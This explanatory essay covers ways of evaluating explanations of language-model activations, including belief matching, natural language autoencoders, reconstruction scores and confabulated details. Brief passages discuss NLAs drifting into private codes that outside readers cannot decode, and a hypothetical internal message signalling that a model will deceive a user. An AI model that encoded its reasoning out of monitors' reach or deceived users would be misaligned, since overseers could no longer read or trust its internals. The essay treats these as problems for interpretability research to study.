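# Judging interpretations of a model's internals by the beliefs they give a reader

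## What it means to judge an explanation by a reader's beliefs

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, turns text into numbers, passes them through a stack of layers, and turns the result back into text. Interpretability research studies what happens in between. One of its basic objects is the activation, which is the vector (an ordered list of numbers) that the model computes at a given layer for each token (a word or piece of a word). At layer 20 of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, each activation has 3,584 numbers, according to the model card *NLA Activation Reconstructor*. A page of 500 tokens therefore produces 500 of these lists at that layer.

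In a transformer, the dominant design for language models, each layer reads the running vector and adds its own output to it, so by layer 20 the vector is a sum of the earlier layers' outputs. Its entries come without labels, and labelling them one at a time explains little. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), reports that a single neuron often responds strongly to several seemingly unrelated concepts, and that a concept may instead correspond to a direction across many entries.

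There is also no known correct answer to check an explanation against. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) write, "We lack ground truth for the information encoded in an activation in general." Years of close study don't always provide it. Barez and colleagues describe research on networks that learn group operations, a family of abstract arithmetic that includes adding hours on a clock. One team published an explanation of the learned algorithm in 2023. A second team argued in 2024 that it was incomplete and proposed a different one. In 2025 a third team showed that both were incomplete and offered a broader account that covered both.

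From here on, an explanation is a text or other readable message that someone offers as the meaning of an activation. For example, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a rhyming couplet, about someone who saw a carrot and had to grab it. They then used a second model, half of a pair called a natural language autoencoder (NLA), to put the activation at the line break into words. The text described a humorous verse, probably about a rabbit, and Opus did end its next line with "rabbit". But the text also attributed the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" to the input, which doesn't contain it.

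Anyone can catch the false claim about the jacket by looking at the input. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the company's plain-language account of the method, says the same kind of error could affect claims about the model's internal reasoning, where there is no text to check. Even when a claim can be checked against the input, the input contains facts that the activation may have lost. If the couplet had mentioned a white jacket, the claim would have been true of the text even if nothing in the activation recorded it. So an explanation needs some test that ties it to the activation itself.

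### Readers, priors and posteriors

One way to test an explanation is to measure what a reader, either a person or a model, believes after reading it. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026), the reader is a language model. It sees the explanation but not the source text, and chooses among candidate answers to a question. The researchers can then look up the probability it gave to each answer. One of the paper's examples uses the sentence "Alice lent Bob a book", with a reader who knows that the two people are Alice and Bob. If the explanation says only that someone lent a book, the reader can do no better than assign each of them a probability of one half of being the lender. If the explanation names the lender, the probability for Alice should rise towards 1.

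The probabilities that a reader holds before seeing the explanation are the prior. The probabilities afterwards are the posterior. Bayes' rule connects them:

P(x | e) = P(e | x) × P(x) / P(e)

Here x is a possibility, such as "the input was a recipe", and e is a piece of evidence, such as an explanation. P(x) is the prior and P(x | e) is the posterior. P(e | x) is the probability of the evidence if x is true, and P(e) is its probability averaged over all the possibilities.

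Suppose one in ten of the texts a model processes is a recipe, so the reader's prior for "recipe" is 10%, and the explanation mentions an oven for 80% of recipes and 5% of other texts. Out of 1,000 texts, 100 are recipes, and the explanation mentions an oven for 80 of them. It also mentions an oven for 45 of the other 900 texts. So 80 of the 125 explanations that mention an oven come from recipes, and after reading one of them, the reader's posterior for "recipe" is 64%.

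For a reader at a cookery site, where half of all texts are recipes, the prior is 50% and the same explanation raises it to a posterior of 94%. Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard (2025), in *A Communication-First Account of Explanation*, argue that explanations in general depend on the listener in this way. In their example, Bob asks Alice why she is so tanned, and she answers that she was just in Rome. That is a good answer if Bob can infer that she spent time in the sun there, but a worse one if he knows that it rained in Rome all week. Their subject is how people answer each other's "why" questions, not how to interpret vectors of numbers, but the prior plays the same role in both because that role follows from Bayes' rule.

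An activation is evidence about the input that produced it. Someone who knew exactly how a model turns inputs into activations could use Bayes' rule to work out a probability for every input that might have produced a given activation. Those probabilities are the target posterior. On this view, an explanation is faithful when it leaves the reader with the same probabilities, and belief matching scores an explanation by how close the reader's probabilities are to the target posterior. If the target posterior for "recipe" is 64%, an explanation that leaves the reader at 95% has made the reader too sure, even if the input was a recipe.

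*Translating Neuralese* (Andreas, Dragan and Klein, 2017) used this idea to translate the messages that neural networks send each other in cooperative games. It paired each message with the English phrase that gives a listener the most similar beliefs. How to test explanations of activations became a more pressing question in May 2026, when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released their code and a set of trained NLAs so other researchers could generate such explanations in bulk.

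### Five tests that can disagree

Belief matching has four main rivals, and all five tests will come up repeatedly.

- In belief matching, researchers compare the reader's posterior over inputs with the target posterior.
- In reconstruction, a second model rebuilds the activation from the explanation alone, and researchers measure how closely the copy resembles the original.
- In behaviour prediction, a reader uses the explanation to predict what the model will do, for instance whether it will answer a request, refuse it or ask for clarification.
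- In probing, researchers train a small model to predict a chosen property from the activation, to find out whether the information is there to decode.
- In causal intervention, researchers change the activation and observe whether the output changes in the way the explanation would lead them to expect.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) uses a well-known example of the last of these as its benchmark. When Claude Haiku 3.5 is asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, an internal signal associated with Texas becomes active before the model answers "Austin". When researchers replaced that signal with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". If the signal were irrelevant to the answer, the swap should not have changed the answer in this way.

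Šekrst and Geld bring up the example because they think reconstruction checks something else. A text can contain enough information to pick out one activation among many while describing it wrongly. Similarly, the number on a cloakroom ticket identifies the right coat without describing it. Whether NLA explanations are much like this is partly an empirical question, but the possibility is enough to show that passing one test doesn't guarantee passing another.

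The disagreement can go further than that. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) examines three existing tests for a different kind of explanation, which picks out the parts of an input on which a prediction depends. To measure sufficiency, a researcher keeps only the selected words and checks that the model's confidence in its prediction barely falls. To measure comprehensiveness, the researcher deletes those words and checks that the confidence falls a lot. Suppose a film review contains the words "superb acting and a wonderful script", and the explanation selects only "superb". That word may well be enough for a positive verdict, so the explanation does well on sufficiency. But it does badly on comprehensiveness, because "wonderful" still supports the same verdict after "superb" is deleted.

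Their remaining test, infidelity, applies to explanations that give every part of the input an importance score. The researcher alters the input and compares the actual change in the model's confidence with the change that the scores predict. Shanklin and colleagues show that any two of the three tests can rank two explanations of the same output in opposite orders, so the choice of test partly determines which explanation is judged better.

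This result is about selected words and importance scores, so it may not apply to texts about activations. But those three tests all compare the model's confidence on the original input with its confidence on an altered one. The five tests above have less in common, so they are unlikely to agree better. According to Barez and colleagues, the field has no accepted standard that could settle the matter, and it remains open whether explanations of a model's mechanisms have an objective ground truth.

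### A model with three bits

The target posterior cannot be calculated exactly for a real language model, because there are far too many possible inputs to go through. It helps to have a model small enough to work out by hand. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) takes a similar approach at a larger scale. It uses a story and a marketplace scenario, both built by filling in fixed templates so that the true content of every activation can be computed.

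The model here is much smaller. Its input is three bits, A, B and C, and each of the eight possible inputs, from 000 to 111, has a prior probability of 1/8. The activation stores A and B but not C, and the model outputs A.

In the input 110, A and B are 1 and C is 0. The activation stores A and B as the pair (1, 1), and the output is 1. C can't be recovered from the activation. B can, but the output never depends on it. Changing the stored B from 1 to 0 leaves the output the same, whereas changing the stored A flips it.

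Bayes' rule gives the target posterior. The inputs 110 and 111 always produce the activation (1, 1), and the other six never do, so the probability of this activation is 2/8 = 1/4. The posterior for 110 is therefore (1 × 1/8) / (1/4) = 1/2, and the posterior for 111 is the same. The actual input was 110, but a reader can't tell it from 111 using the activation alone.

Now suppose that four writers each offer an explanation of this activation:

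- E1: "A is 1 and B is 1."
- E2: "A is 1."
- E3: "A, B and C are all 1."
- E4: "A is 0 and B is 0", in a code that swaps 0 and 1.

A reader's beliefs afterwards depend on how the reader treats the sentence. The simplest reader, whom Harding and colleagues call the literal listener, takes it at face value. This reader rules out every input for which the sentence is false and divides the probability among the remaining inputs in proportion to the prior. In Bayes' rule, P(e | x) then has one fixed value wherever the sentence is true and is zero everywhere else. Unlike the reader in the oven example, who allowed for explanations that mention an oven when there is no recipe, the literal listener makes no allowance for mistakes. Nor does the literal listener ask why the writer chose this sentence over another. Harding and colleagues also model listeners who do ask that, but they build those models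 on the literal listener.

All eight inputs start out equally probable, so those consistent with a piece of evidence remain equally probable. E2 is true of four inputs, so each of those gets 1/4. The table gives the probability of each input given each piece of evidence, assuming the reader takes all four sentences at face value.

| Evidence | 000 | 001 | 010 | 011 | 100 | 101 | 110 | 111 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
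| None (the prior) | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| The activation (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| E1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| E2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| E3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| E4 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

E3 makes the reader certain of an input that did not occur. Its claim about C is a guess, because a writer who sees only the activation cannot know C. If the input had been 111, the activation would have been the same and the guess would have been correct.

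E4 goes wrong in another way, because its writer has the right information about both stored bits but reports it in a code that swaps the digits. A reader who knows the code can swap them back and reach the same posterior as from E1, but one who doesn't ends up certain that A and B are both 0. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) analyses consistent relabellings of this kind for NLAs. In an NLA, the model that writes the explanation and the model that turns it back into an activation train together, so they could end up using a code that an outside reader doesn't know.

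## Matching the reader's beliefs about the input

Andreas and colleagues made the most detailed argument for belief matching nine years before NLAs, using games they set up between pairs of small neural networks. In one game, two cars have to cross an intersection without colliding. Neither driver can see the other car, so they must coordinate by message. When both drivers are networks, each message is a vector of 64 numbers.

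The vectors get their meanings from training, which rewards the networks for playing well together, rather than from a programmer. Over many games, the networks learn to send messages that help. Someone who watches two trained networks drive can see that the messages work, but not how. The messages might encode each car's exact coordinates at every step, or they might only signal when a car enters or leaves the intersection. Andreas and colleagues call this kind of code "neuralese" and tried to build a dictionary that translates between it and short English phrases.

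### Meaning as belief

Translation software normally learns from parallel text, such as the same speech in French and English. No such text exists for English and neuralese, because nobody speaks both. Pairing the messages that people and networks send in the same situations wouldn't reliably produce translations, because two speakers may report different things about the same situation. In slides for a talk on the work, Andreas and colleagues contrast a report of a move from square (0,3) to square (1,4) with the phrase "In the intersection". Both could be true of the same car at the same moment, but neither is a translation of the other.

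What the two languages do share is the game. Andreas and colleagues propose that two messages mean the same thing if they lead a listener to the same belief about the speaker's situation. (The listener is the player who receives the message, and so has the role of the reader.)

To make this precise, write x for what the speaker observes, such as its position and its goal. Write c for what the listener observes, which they call the context, and z for the message. Before the message arrives, the listener's prior for each x is P(x | c). The speaker chooses the message on the basis of x alone, so the probability of the message is P(z | x). Bayes' rule then gives the listener's posterior, which the paper calls β:

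β(x; z, c) = P(z | x) × P(x | c) / Σ P(z | x′) × P(x′ | c)

The sum runs over everything the speaker might have observed. (The published formula has P(c | x) where P(x | c) stands here. The two versions agree if all the speaker's observations are equally probable to begin with.)

To use the formula, we only need to know how often speakers send z in each situation, so it applies to a vector of 64 numbers as readily as to an English phrase. This is the idea's main attraction for interpretability. Andreas and colleagues suggest applying it beyond games, to any network in which one part encodes an input and another part decodes it. For an activation, x is the input to the model, z is the activation, and β is the target posterior.

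Suppose the other car is equally likely to be heading north or waiting. Its network sends a certain vector 80% of the time when the car is heading north and 20% of the time when it is waiting, so a listener who receives that vector should be 80% sure that the car is heading north. Now suppose people say "going north" 40% of the time when they are heading north and 10% of the time when they are waiting. That phrase also leaves the listener 80% sure, so it is a perfect translation of the vector, even though people use it half as often as the network uses the vector.

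A translator that picks the phrase people most often use in the same situations could choose differently. If people say "ok" half the time whatever they are doing, "ok" accompanies the vector in 50% of cases and "going north" in only 34%. This translator would pick "ok", which gives the listener no information about where the car is heading.

### Scoring a translation

Two messages can produce the same belief in one context and different beliefs in another, just as the same explanation left the reader at the cookery site and the general reader with different posteriors. So Andreas and colleagues compare beliefs across contexts. The score for translating z as z′ is

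q(z, z′) = the average over contexts c of KL(β(z, c) ‖ β(z′, c))

where KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(x) log(P(x) / Q(x)) is the KL divergence, one of several ways to measure the distance between two sets of probabilities. It is zero when they are identical and grows as they move apart. With natural logarithms, "going north" scores 0 in the example above and "ok" scores 0.19.

The three-bit model from earlier has only one context, because every reader starts with the same prior. The explanation "A is 1 and B is 1" scores 0. "A is 1" scores 0.69, because it spreads the reader's belief over four inputs when only two are consistent with the activation. "A, B and C are all 1" scores infinity, because it rules out an input that has probability one half given the activation.

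In a real game there are too many situations and contexts to add up, so Andreas and colleagues estimate q by sampling:

1. Draw pairs of observations (x, c) at random from the game.
2. For each pair, draw some distractors, which are other things the speaker might have observed given what the listener sees. In a game where both players see two colours and only the speaker knows which is the target, the distractor is the other colour.
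3. Look up how probable the vector and the English phrase are in the true situation and in each distractor.
4. Use these probabilities to estimate the KL divergence between the two beliefs.
5. Average the results, giving more weight to situations in which both messages are probable.

The program does this for every phrase in a fixed list and returns the one with the lowest score.

Step 3 requires a model of each language. The network's own policy provides most of the model for the vectors, although Andreas and colleagues train a second network to imitate it without access to its memory. During training, they add random noise to the messages, which smooths these probabilities. For English, they fit a small network to recorded human messages.

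This reliance on human data has led to a disagreement about what the method requires. Levy, Paradise and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Translation of Emergent Communication*, write that it "crucially used parallel" pairs of network and English messages, whereas Andreas and colleagues say they have no parallel data. Andreas and colleagues are right in the sense that the method doesn't assume that messages sent in the same situation are translations of each other. But it does need many examples of people describing the kinds of situation the network faces, which can be hard to get.

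The exact KL divergence also contains a term for how common each message is overall, which Andreas and colleagues treat as constant. If the program drops this term, the estimate for "going north" in the example above rises from 0 to 0.69 while the estimate for "ok" stays at 0.19, so the program would choose the uninformative phrase after all. Rescaling each message's probabilities to add up to 1 over the true situation and its distractors would avoid this. Andreas and colleagues mention another remedy, estimating the missing term with a learned model.

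### When the right action needs a false belief

Andreas and colleagues contrast two views of what a message means. The semantic view defines its meaning as the belief it produces about the speaker's situation, while the pragmatic view defines it as the behaviour it produces in the listener.

They use a game about three shapes to show how the two can differ. The speaker sees one of the shapes and sends a word, and the listener must pull a lever marked "large" or "small" to match the shape's size. One language has a name for each shape, while the other has only the words "few" and "many", for the number of sides. The argument works if the shapes are a large one with few sides, a large hexagon and a small one with many sides.

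Now a speaker of the first language says "hexagon", and a translator has to choose between "few" and "many". After hearing "many", the listener thinks the shape is equally likely to be the hexagon or the small one. This belief is vague but includes the truth, and the listener has to guess which lever to pull. After hearing "few", the listener is certain that the shape is the large one with few sides, which is wrong but leads them to pull the correct lever every time.

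So the pragmatic view favours "few" and the semantic view favours "many". By the measure above, "many" is 0.69 away from the belief "hexagon" would have produced, and "few" is infinitely far from it. Andreas and colleagues accept that the pragmatic choice would be natural if the only aim were to help people and machines work together. They choose the semantic one because they also want users to understand the system, and a translation chosen only for its results can mislead users about what the speaker observed.

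An explanation of an activation could likewise lead a reader to predict a model's output correctly through a false belief about the input. The hexagon example doesn't show how often that happens, and it depends on the second language having too few words. If that language had a word for "large", the translator could use it to get the right lever pulled without giving the listener a false belief, although the listener still wouldn't know which large shape it was.

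The pragmatic view is still used, and the setting that prompted the 2017 work has returned on a larger scale. *Beyond tokens* (2026) surveys systems in which language models pass each other internal vectors instead of text. *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (2026) tests such messages by how much they shift the receiving model's behaviour. This is a sensible way to check whether a message has any effect, but it can't distinguish "few" from a true report of a large hexagon, because both would have the same effect on the lever.

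### What a close match guarantees

Andreas and colleagues' Proposition 1 limits how much reward can be lost by choosing translations for the accuracy of the beliefs they produce, a loss that might worry a supporter of the pragmatic view. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the listener always takes the action with the highest expected reward given its beliefs. If q(z, z′) is at most D, then replacing z with its translation z′ lowers the expected reward by at most √(2D).

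The proof uses the total variation distance δ, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two people assign to any one event. By Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, δ is at most √(KL/2), where KL is the KL divergence. The average of δ over contexts is therefore at most √(D/2).

Next, if two people's beliefs differ by δ, their estimates of the expected reward from any action differ by at most δ. If δ is 0.1 and the best action, given what the original message conveys, has an expected reward of 0.9, a listener who hears the translation will expect at least 0.8 from that action.

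This listener may prefer another action, but only if it looks at least as good, so its expected reward under the listener's belief is also at least 0.8. Under the original belief, the chosen action's expected reward could be another 0.1 lower, so it is at least 0.7. The total loss is at most 2δ, which is at most √(2D) because δ is at most √(D/2).

The guarantee is only useful when D is very small:

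| D | Largest possible loss of reward, √(2D) |
|---|---|
| 0.00125 | 0.05 |
| 0.02 | 0.2 |
| 0.125 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 1 |

Since rewards only run from 0 to 1, the bound is uninformative once D reaches 0.5. Translating "hexagon" as "many" has a divergence of 0.69, which is past that point. The true loss is often much smaller than the bound allows, but one would have to measure it to know.

The proposition also makes strong assumptions. It covers games with one message and one action, where the reward depends only on that action and on what the two players observe. It assumes that the listener forms exactly the belief β(z′, c), which requires knowing how often people use the phrase in every situation. Andreas and colleagues call these games idealized and present the result as a source of intuition.

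The proof also has a gap. The score q averages over contexts in which both the original message and the translation are probable, while the reward depends on all the contexts in which the listener has to act. The proof treats these two averages as the same, and the bound can fail when they differ.

This example has three equally probable situations. In situation 1, the listener can already see everything the speaker sees. In situations 2 and 3, the listener knows only that it is in one of those two. The network always sends z in situations 1 and 2 and never in situation 3. People use the phrase z′ 99% of the time in situation 1, 1% in situation 2 and 9% in situation 3. The listener gets a reward of 1 for correctly naming the situation.

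With the original message, the listener is always right. With the translation, the listener is still right in situation 1 but always wrong in situation 2, where the phrase leaves them 90% sure of situation 3. Situation 2 accounts for half the occasions on which the network sends z, so the loss is 0.5. But q gives situation 2 a weight of only 1%, because people rarely use the phrase there. The weighted divergence between the two beliefs is therefore only 0.023, for which the bound gives a maximum loss of 0.21.

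Weighting each context by how often the network sends the message in it fixes the problem. The score in this example then rises to 1.15, which correctly gives no guarantee, and the proof holds. The problem also disappears if there is only one context, as when a single reader with a fixed prior reads explanations of activations. It would matter to anyone who wanted one score to cover many readers with different background knowledge.

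Proposition 2 is about unusual strategies. Suppose different groups of people play the game differently and use different phrases. Some drivers might give their position on the map, for example, while others give it relative to the other car. If only one group's phrases match the network's messages exactly, belief matching will translate the messages into that group's phrases, however small the group is, because it chooses the lowest score. An exact match is a strict requirement, but the principle is useful. There is no reason to expect a network to play the way most people do, and a translator that prefers common phrases would tend to hide the difference.

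### Colours, birds and cars

Andreas and colleagues tried the method on three games. In the first, both players see two colours, and the speaker has to convey which is the target. The English phrases are single words from a large collection of colour names. The second game uses photographs of birds instead, and the phrases are the 50 most common two-word combinations in a set of written descriptions. The third is the driving game. They recorded 382 rounds of it between pairs of online workers, who were told to imagine driving in thick fog and could send messages of one to three words.

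To measure belief, Andreas and colleagues gave a listener a translated message and two possible situations, and the listener had to guess which one the speaker was in, so chance accuracy was 0.50. For translations into English, the listener was a simulated person: a simple program, fitted to human data, that scores how well a set of words fits a situation. They report that it matched real people's judgements 83% of the time for colours and 77% for both birds and driving, though how well such a program can stand in for people is a separate question.

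They compared belief matching with two alternatives. One picks a phrase at random. The other, direct translation, picks the phrase that people are most likely to use in the situations where the network sends the vector. Andreas and colleagues report these scores:

| Game | Who speaks | Who listens | Random | Direct | Belief matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colours | Network | Simulated person | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.86 |
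| Colours | Person | Network | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Birds | Network | Simulated person | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.75 |
| Birds | Person | Network | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Driving | Network | Simulated person | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.57 |
| Driving | Person | Network | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.61 |

Belief matching does best in every row. Its best result is for colours, where the simulated person does slightly better with translated network messages (0.86) than with messages from real people (0.83). Andreas and colleagues think the network had found a better way to describe colours than the people in the data, and that the translation preserved it. The translations also give some idea of which features the networks use. For one pair of birds, the best phrases for the network's message were "large bird", "black wings" and "black crown", which suggests that it was using size and colour.

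Driving is much harder. Direct translation does worse than chance in both directions. Belief matching does better than chance, but it scores only 0.57 when the network sends messages to the simulated person, which is the direction that matters to someone who wants to understand the network. Two networks using their own vectors score 0.85 on the same test, so the translation loses most of the information that they exchange.

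The researchers also measured behaviour in the driving game by replaying a real person's moves and messages, translating the messages into neuralese, and letting a network drive the other car. The average reward was 1.54 with belief matching, 1.49 with direct translation and 1.35 with random messages. Two networks together got 1.93. Better beliefs therefore brought only a small gain in reward over direct translation and none in the share of games completed, which was 67% with both methods. This test covers only translation from English, because the replayed person ignores the network's messages.

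These results are encouraging for the criterion, but they test only part of it. Belief matching is supposed to give the listener the right probabilities, but the guessing game only checks which of two situations the listener thinks is more probable. A listener who is 51% sure gets the same score as one who is 99% sure, so an explanation that made listeners far too confident could still do very well.

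The messages were also very short. With a fixed list of words or phrases, a program can score every candidate and pick the best. The NLA explanation of the rhyming couplet ran to five paragraphs, and there are too many texts of that length to list. Scoring one given explanation is still possible, but it requires a way to find out what a reader believes after reading several paragraphs, and a way to work out the target posterior for a model whose inputs are far more varied than positions on an eight-by-eight grid.

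### What later work did with the idea

The closest follow-up, *Analogs of Linguistic Structure in Deep Representations* (Andreas and Klein, 2017), appeared a few months later. It used a game in which the speaker sees up to 20 objects and has to tell the listener which belong to a chosen set. Andreas and Klein wanted to know whether a network's vector meant the same thing as a person's description of the same set.

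The vector and the person's description can pick out the same objects in one scene without meaning the same thing. If the red objects in a scene are exactly the circles, for example, "red" and "circle" pick out the same set. So Andreas and Klein kept the vector fixed, swapped in other scenes, and compared the objects the network's listener chose with those the person's description would pick out.

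The two agreed on 92% of individual objects, on every object in a scene 63% of the time, and on every object in all the sampled scenes for 35% of messages. A simple alternative theory, that the vector picks out only exact copies of the original objects, scored 74%, 27% and 5%. Andreas and Klein also found a single linear transformation that roughly negates a vector, such as turning "red" into "not red". After the transformation, the listener's choices agreed with the negated description on 97% of objects.

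This supports the idea that a vector can be close in meaning to an English phrase, and the test is stricter than the guessing game. But the listener was the network that had trained with the speaker, so the result is about what the vectors convey to that network, and no person had to form a belief from a translation.

*Neural Babel*, a more recent UniReps project, trained a translator for a similar game with 72 possible rules, such as "red and circle". The translator produced exactly the right rule 38% of the time, and a rule that picked out the right objects in the scene at hand 43% of the time. By Andreas and Klein's argument, the 43% figure overstates how well the translator captures meaning, because a wrong rule can pick out the right objects by coincidence. About 39% of the translator's outputs weren't meaningful rules at all, an error that can't occur when a program chooses from a fixed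 list of phrases.

Levy and colleagues went further and used no matched examples. They trained a translator on a collection of network messages about images and a separate collection of English captions. They scored its output by how much its wording overlapped with human captions of the target image, and by how well a separate model judged the text to fit the image. They found that the translations usually caught the main objects or themes but missed finer details. Neither score measures what a reader would conclude, so a translation could share many words with a caption and still leave a reader unable to tell the target from a similar image.

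The forum post *Reflections on Neuralese* raises an objection to translating messages by the contexts in which they occur. Suppose a user asks a model for secure code. One internal message might mean that the model will write the code faithfully, and another that it will deceive the user. Both occur in response to the same request, so a translator that works from contexts would translate them the same way.

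This objection to belief matching succeeds if x includes only what the speaker observes, because the two messages then lead to the same belief. If x also includes the speaker's plans, they lead to different beliefs. In the 2017 experiments, x included only the speaker's observations. A network's message could depend on its memory as well as its current observation, but the model that Andreas and colleagues used for translation left out the memory, so the translation would have lost anything a message conveyed about the memory alone.

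NLA training rewards reconstruction instead, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues don't mention belief matching among the precedents they discuss. But Denamganaï has since run a test on NLAs that resembles the guessing game. A language model wrote a short true account of each of 96 conversations with Qwen2.5-7B and 93 with Gemma-3-12B, another open model, then made false versions by changing one or two claims. A reader had to rank the accounts using only the NLA's explanation.

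The score is 0% if the reader does no better than with an explanation of some other activation, and 100% if the ranking is perfect. When the alternatives were accounts of other conversations, readers of Qwen's explanations scored 58% to 74%. When the alternatives were close but false versions of the same account, a language model scored 12% with Qwen's explanations and about 25% with Gemma's. The same language model scored 92% to 100% when it had the conversation itself.

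So the choice of distractors matters a great deal. Sampling them at random, as the 2017 algorithm does, mostly tests broad distinctions. An explanation can pass that test and still leave the reader unable to reject a false account that is nearly right. Using nearly right accounts as distractors makes the test harder, but a low score doesn't always mean the explanation is poor, because the activation may have lost the detail that separates the true account from the false one.

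## Rebuilding the activation from the explanation

Anthropic's researchers count an explanation as good if it leads to an accurate reconstruction of the activation. This test appeals to them because it requires only the activation, which they can copy out of the model, so they can score an explanation without knowing what the activation means. Belief matching requires a target posterior, which nobody can calculate for a real language model.

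The three-bit model, with its stored pair (1, 1), illustrates what this test rewards. A second model can rebuild the pair exactly from "A is 1 and B is 1", but not from "A is 1", because B could be either 0 or 1. In the second case, its best guess is (1, 1/2), which has a squared error of 1/4. So far, reconstruction and belief matching agree.

But "A, B and C are all 1" also allows a perfect reconstruction, because the guess about C doesn't affect the two stored numbers. Belief matching gives that explanation the worst possible score. The coded message "A is 0 and B is 0" allows a perfect reconstruction too, as long as the second model knows the code. Researchers have since found both problems in trained networks, but codes only in small ones.

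### How an NLA learns

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues build an NLA from two copies of the model they want to study. They call that model the target and leave it unchanged. One copy becomes the verbalizer. The researchers prompt it to describe an activation, and the prompt contains a placeholder token. A language model normally converts each token into a vector before its first layer, but the researchers replace the placeholder's vector with the activation multiplied by a constant. The verbalizer then writes an explanation one token at a time.

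The other copy becomes the reconstructor. The researchers remove the layers after the one the activation came from. The reconstructor is given the explanation, but not the input text or the activation. A simple learned transformation then turns its vector at the last token into a guess at the original activation.

Fresh copies can't do this straight away. The verbalizer has never come across an activation in the place of a word, and it produces nonsense. So training begins with a warm start:

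1. The researchers cut documents off at random points and record the target's activation at the last token.
2. They ask Claude Opus 4.5 to read the text up to that point and list the four or five features that a language model would find most important for predicting what comes next.
3. They train the verbalizer to write this summary from the activation, and the reconstructor to produce the activation from the summary.

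Opus doesn't see the activation, so its summaries are guesses about what a model might be tracking. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that this introduces unknown biases. The summaries are short paragraphs with topic headings, and this style persists through the rest of training. Their content may also matter. Lek and colleagues cite a study in which different warm starts led to similar reconstruction but to explanations that differed in plausibility.

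The researchers then drop the summaries and switch to reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out several outputs and becomes more likely to produce those that earn high rewards. The verbalizer writes a group of explanations for each activation h, and each explanation z earns

reward = −‖h − ĥ(z)‖²

where ĥ(z) is the reconstructor's guess and ‖h − ĥ(z)‖² is the sum of the squared differences between the two lists of numbers. Meanwhile the reconstructor trains on the same explanations to make better guesses. The researchers rescale every activation to length 1, so only its direction counts.

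This reward doesn't require readable English. In early experiments without the warm start, some verbalizers drifted into garbled text while their reconstruction scores went up. Besides the warm start, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use a KL penalty, which lowers the reward as the verbalizer's word choices move away from those it learned in the warm start. The verbalizer can still learn to use a strange phrase, but only if the phrase improves reconstruction enough to outweigh the penalty.

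Copying the input would also earn a high reward without explaining much. The explanations sometimes quote whole sentences, but they are under 500 tokens long and the training texts are longer, so a complete copy wouldn't fit.

The usual summary of the results is the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − (average squared error) / (average squared distance of the activations from their mean)

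A reconstructor that ignored the explanation and always guessed the mean activation would have an FVE of 0, and a perfect one would have an FVE of 1. In the three-bit model, explanations that report only A have an average error of 1/4. The average squared distance from the mean is 1/2, so the FVE is 0.5.

For real models, the warm start gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, and reinforcement learning raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8. With Gemma-3-27B, an open model, reinforcement learning raised the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71 in a day and a half on 16 Nvidia H100 chips.

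### Informative explanations with invented details

A higher FVE might not mean a better explanation, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also ran five evaluations in which they could predict some of what an activation should contain. A grader checked whether the explanations revealed it. Scores rose with FVE for all three Claude models they studied, but not always by much. On the classification task, the score for the Opus 4.6 explanations rose from 83% to 86%.

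FVE seems less useful for comparing models. The NLA for Opus 4.6 had a lower FVE throughout than those for Haiku 3.5 and Haiku 4.5, yet it did best on four of the five evaluations. The researchers also point out that a language model given the input would probably do well on all five. The scores therefore show that the explanations carry information about the input, but they don't show that an NLA is necessary to get that information.

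A stronger argument for the method is that it can reveal things nobody thought to ask about. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes replied to English prompts in Russian or another language. NLA explanations mentioned the reply's language long before the reply began, and often before there was any good reason in the prompt to expect it. This led the researchers to faulty training examples, which paired prompts translated into English with replies still in the original language.

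A method that answers prepared questions would probably have missed this unless someone already suspected a link with the user's native language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues add that asking about Russian would give the answering model a hint. Their other evidence includes an auditing exercise and a test in which editing an explanation changed the model's rhyme.

The weak point is confabulation. Haiku 4.5 split explanations into separate claims and checked each one against the input. For an input about Korean historical records, one explanation described the text as referring to the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a specific source that the text didn't mention. This error is typical, since claims about a text's theme were true more often than claims about names or quotations, and most false claims had at least some connection with the text.

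The researchers hoped to use the reconstructor to identify false claims. If a claim doesn't reflect anything in the activation, deleting it shouldn't make reconstruction worse. On average, deleting true claims hurt reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the results were too noisy to be much help in judging any single claim. Deleting false claims that were related to the text also hurt reconstruction more than deleting unrelated ones. A likely reason is that a wrong detail can carry correct information. For example, the name of the wrong king still identifies the dynasty the text is about, so the verbalizer can be rewarded for including it.

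The researchers also compared the explanation of a text's last token with those of the tokens just before it, and found that claims that recurred were more likely to be true. In practice, they read explanations for themes and try to confirm anything important by other means. An NLA writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so explaining every token is impractical in transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens, and the researchers have to choose which tokens to explain.

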